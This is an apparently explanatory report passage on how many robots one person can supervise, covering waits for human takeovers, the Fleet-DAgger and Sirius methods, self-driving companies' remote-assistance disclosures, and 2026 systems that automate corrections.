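The table compares takeovers of 10 steps, half of them spent switching, with two patterns that have half as many takeovers.

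| How busy the person is with 10-step takeovers | Average wait, 10-step takeovers | Half as many, 20 steps each (same workload) | Half as many, 15 steps each (same steering, less switching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 steps | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 11 |
| 95% | 95 | 190 | 19 |

If takeovers last twice as long but robots request help half as often, the supervisor's workload stays the same and the average wait for help doubles. Total waiting time doesn't change, because there are half as many waits. The longer waits matter little for an arm that can pause over a table, but for a vehicle that needs help within ten seconds, one long wait is worse than two short ones.

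Longer takeovers can also shorten the waits, because they save switching time. In the last column, the waits are shorter whenever the person would otherwise be busy more than a third of the time, and much shorter near full workload.

Robots also wait longer for help when takeovers vary in length. Suppose the supervisor is busy 80% of the time. If every takeover lasts 10 steps, the average wait is 20 steps. If nine in ten last 5 steps and the tenth lasts 55, the average takeover is still 10 steps, but the average wait rises to 65 because a robot is more likely to ask for help during a long takeover than during a short one.

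The model's predicted waits are probably too long for a small fleet, since a robot that is already waiting can't make another request. They are too short if one event, such as a delivery of unfamiliar parts, causes many robots to request help at once.

*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) describes a small real case in which one person guided four robots at once as they planned how to push through cluttered scenes. With a limit of 300 seconds per scene, twenty scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time one by one, but at most 25 minutes in groups of four. The system waited about 15 seconds on average for human input. But planning took slightly longer and succeeded less often than when the person guided one robot at a time.

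### Fleet-DAgger

A fleet with several supervisors also needs a rule for who helps which robot. Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods that Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives every robot a priority score at every step. A supervisor who is steering a robot stays with it for a minimum time, and for longer if its score remains high. A free supervisor goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is available. All the robots run the same policy, so a takeover on one provides training data for the whole fleet.

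The version the team recommends, C.U.R., ranks robots by constraint violation (they have fallen over or dropped their object), then uncertainty (they are in unfamiliar states), then risk (they are likely to fail soon). Early in training, it leaves fallen robots where they are, because they would soon fall again under a weak policy and people can teach more by steering.

The team judges each rule by its return on human effort:

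(M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time),

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. The 1 prevents division by zero. In the experiments the reward was one point per completed task.

In simulation, 10 scripted supervisors supervised 100 robots for 10,000 steps. C.U.R. completed more tasks than the other rules on all three tasks, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. Its lead in what the robots had learned was less clear. Hoque and colleagues ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, during which people restarted fallen robots but never steered them. The table gives the number of successes across the fleet.

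| Who received help during training | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Turning a cube in a robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (demonstrations only) | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The scripted supervisor in control throughout | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

Choosing robots at random produced the best policy for the cube task and came close to C.U.R. on two-legged walking. Some of C.U.R.'s advantage during training therefore seems to come from sending people to robots that needed rescuing, which aren't always the ones the policy can learn most from.

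The team also varied the number of supervisors between 1 and 50. One supervisor could not keep up, because robots fell faster than one person could restart them. On the two walking tasks, 50 people achieved little more than 25, and the return on human effort was highest with 10. The formula for this return multiplies by the number of supervisors, so a team of 5 gets half the score of a team of 10 for the same successes per hour of human time. The peak at 10 therefore doesn't prove that 10 people achieve more per hour of human time than 5.

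Hoque and colleagues tried minimum takeover lengths from 1 to 500 steps and found the best return at 5. With a minimum of 1, people handed back control too early. With a minimum of 20 or more, they stayed in control longer than necessary, and with large minimums, fallen robots lay idle while people were busy with other robots. However, these supervisors switched between robots instantly. If switching took time, very short takeovers would be less efficient, and the best minimum would probably be longer than 5 steps.

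In a small physical test, two people helped four robot arms push blocks, and C.U.R. beat the alternatives by a narrow margin. The team suspects that uncertainty is a less reliable guide to when a robot needs help if the helpers are real people, whose inconsistent choices can make a robot look uncertain when it doesn't need help.

### Sirius and the falling share of takeovers

The limit on robots per person should rise as a policy improves, because U grows. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) tracked this over several rounds with a system called Sirius. Sirius is human-gated, and its takeovers ensure that every attempt succeeds. The policy retrains while the robot works, and the new version runs the robot in the next round.

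Sirius weights the training data according to who was in control. It gives human corrections half of the total weight, however rare they are. It gives no weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because the operator took about that long, roughly two seconds, to react to a mistake. Sirius also capped the stored data at 500 attempts by discarding those with the fewest takeovers. This worked at least as well as keeping all the data, although on one task only 15% of it remained.

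The share of time that people controlled the robot fell over three rounds on all four tasks, which included inserting gears and packing coffee pods with a real robot arm. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a column, takeovers became rarer and shorter. Liu and colleagues interpret this as growing trust in the robot. Trust alone could lead an operator to let errors pass, but the human and robot together still completed every attempt, so the robot must have needed less help.

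The operator's workload fell per task completed, but not per round. Each round continued until the human-controlled steps reached a third of the number in the first demonstrations, so the amount of steering per round was fixed. When the share of steps under human control fell, the round lasted longer. If the share dropped from 30% to 10%, for example, the operator would steer for the same time but watch a session three times as long.

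Sirius also requires a person to watch constantly, so fewer takeovers do not by themselves allow one person to supervise more robots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that a single operator did each task and that a percentage of steps is a crude measure of workload.

### What robot operators disclose

In 2026, some self-driving vehicle companies published figures on the staff who help their fleets remotely. Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives the clearest figure. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per person, although not all the cars would have been on the road at once. Having 70 people on duty around the clock provides 11,760 staff hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, including time spent waiting for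 requests.

Waymo's remote staff advise a finished system. Waymo told Congress that its staff have never driven its cars remotely on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The car sends a question, a person answers, and the software determines whether to act on the answer. A person who takes over a learning robot has to steer it, so Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per person can't be used to estimate how many such robots one person could supervise.

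The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. It describes Tesla as an exception to the rule that remote staff only advise the car, because Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often people help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies, and gave no ratio of people to trucks. May Mobility argued that such numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Markey's office published one-way signal delays ranging from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. These delays exclude the person's reaction time, so they don't measure switching latency.

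Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. The ratio reflects what regulators considered safe and politically acceptable, so it doesn't measure how many vehicles one person could handle.

None of these companies has published a comparable figure for takeovers that train a robot. Outsiders cannot calculate U, I or L for their fleets because no company has published the time between requests, the length of each takeover and the time lost in switching.

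### Who pays, and when

Human time spent during training can reduce the time people spend later. In the Fleet-DAgger tests without steering, two-legged robots fell 11,925 times with a policy trained only on demonstrations and 289 times with one trained with C.U.R. At five steps per restart, the first policy would keep roughly six people fully occupied, while the second would take about a seventh of one person's time. Both policies had used about the same amount of human time in training, so the saving came from how people spent it. The robots were simulated and the supervisors scripted, though, and a real humanoid takes longer to pick up.

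Larger fleets recover the time spent on training sooner. Suppose 200 extra hours of takeovers reduce the help each robot needs from three minutes per hour of operation to one. Supervisors recover those 200 hours after 6,000 robot-hours. A fleet of 100 robots reaches that in 60 hours, while a customer with a single robot working 40 hours a week would need almost three years. The developer therefore has more reason than the customer to provide the extra takeovers, provided one policy suits every site. If each warehouse needs its own corrections, the time spent on them has to be recovered from the robots in that warehouse.

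The costs and savings may also fall to different parties. A developer who pays for training and then sells the robots gains from the time saved by the customer's staff only by charging a higher price. If the developer also runs the remote help desk, it saves its own staff's time. It can also learn from requests after deployment, as Aurora does when it reviews recorded sessions to improve its product.

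On this view, longer takeovers can be worthwhile even when they take more of the trainer's time, but only if the resulting policy needs less help.

### Replacing the person

Two systems from 2026 try to avoid the limit by automating the takeovers. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simpler one, AutoSERL, which is built around a single recorded demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In most of the experiments, the system permanently stopped making corrections once the robot had succeeded in an episode with fewer than ten of them.

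AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 on six tasks, such as inserting a plug and hanging up a spoon. It trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of them, and took half as long on the spoon task. HIL-SERL had a person making corrections and started from 20 demonstrations.

Most of the remaining human work comes before training, when someone records the demonstration, replays it to choose two recovery points, and sets the thresholds. People still labelled successes by hand during training. Every task involved one held object and one target, and in these comparisons the objects always started in the same place.

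AutoSERL did less well when Lin and colleagues tested it on other tasks. People still had to control the robot for 14% of training steps on average, and for 34% on the towel-folding task. After one failed grasp, for example, AutoSERL returned the empty gripper to the demonstrated path and carried on without the ring it was supposed to move.

Lin and colleagues' system, UniIntervene++, chooses between three controllers: the policy in training, one that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and one that follows a programmed plan for the task, including steps such as reopening the gripper. The system learns which choice tends to lead to success, and regularly runs the policy unassisted to check how much it has improved. On the ring task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

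Software and people together controlled the robot for 56% of training steps, slightly more than people alone did under HIL-SERL, but software provided most of this help. Without the programmed plan, the policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks in that test. People therefore still provide demonstrations and a task plan in advance, and Lin and colleagues don't report how long these took to prepare.

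Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and the person steered for 0.3% of that time, or about 24 seconds. If steering were the supervisor's only work, one person could supervise more than 300 such robots. But if the human safety override works only when someone is watching, the number could be as low as one.
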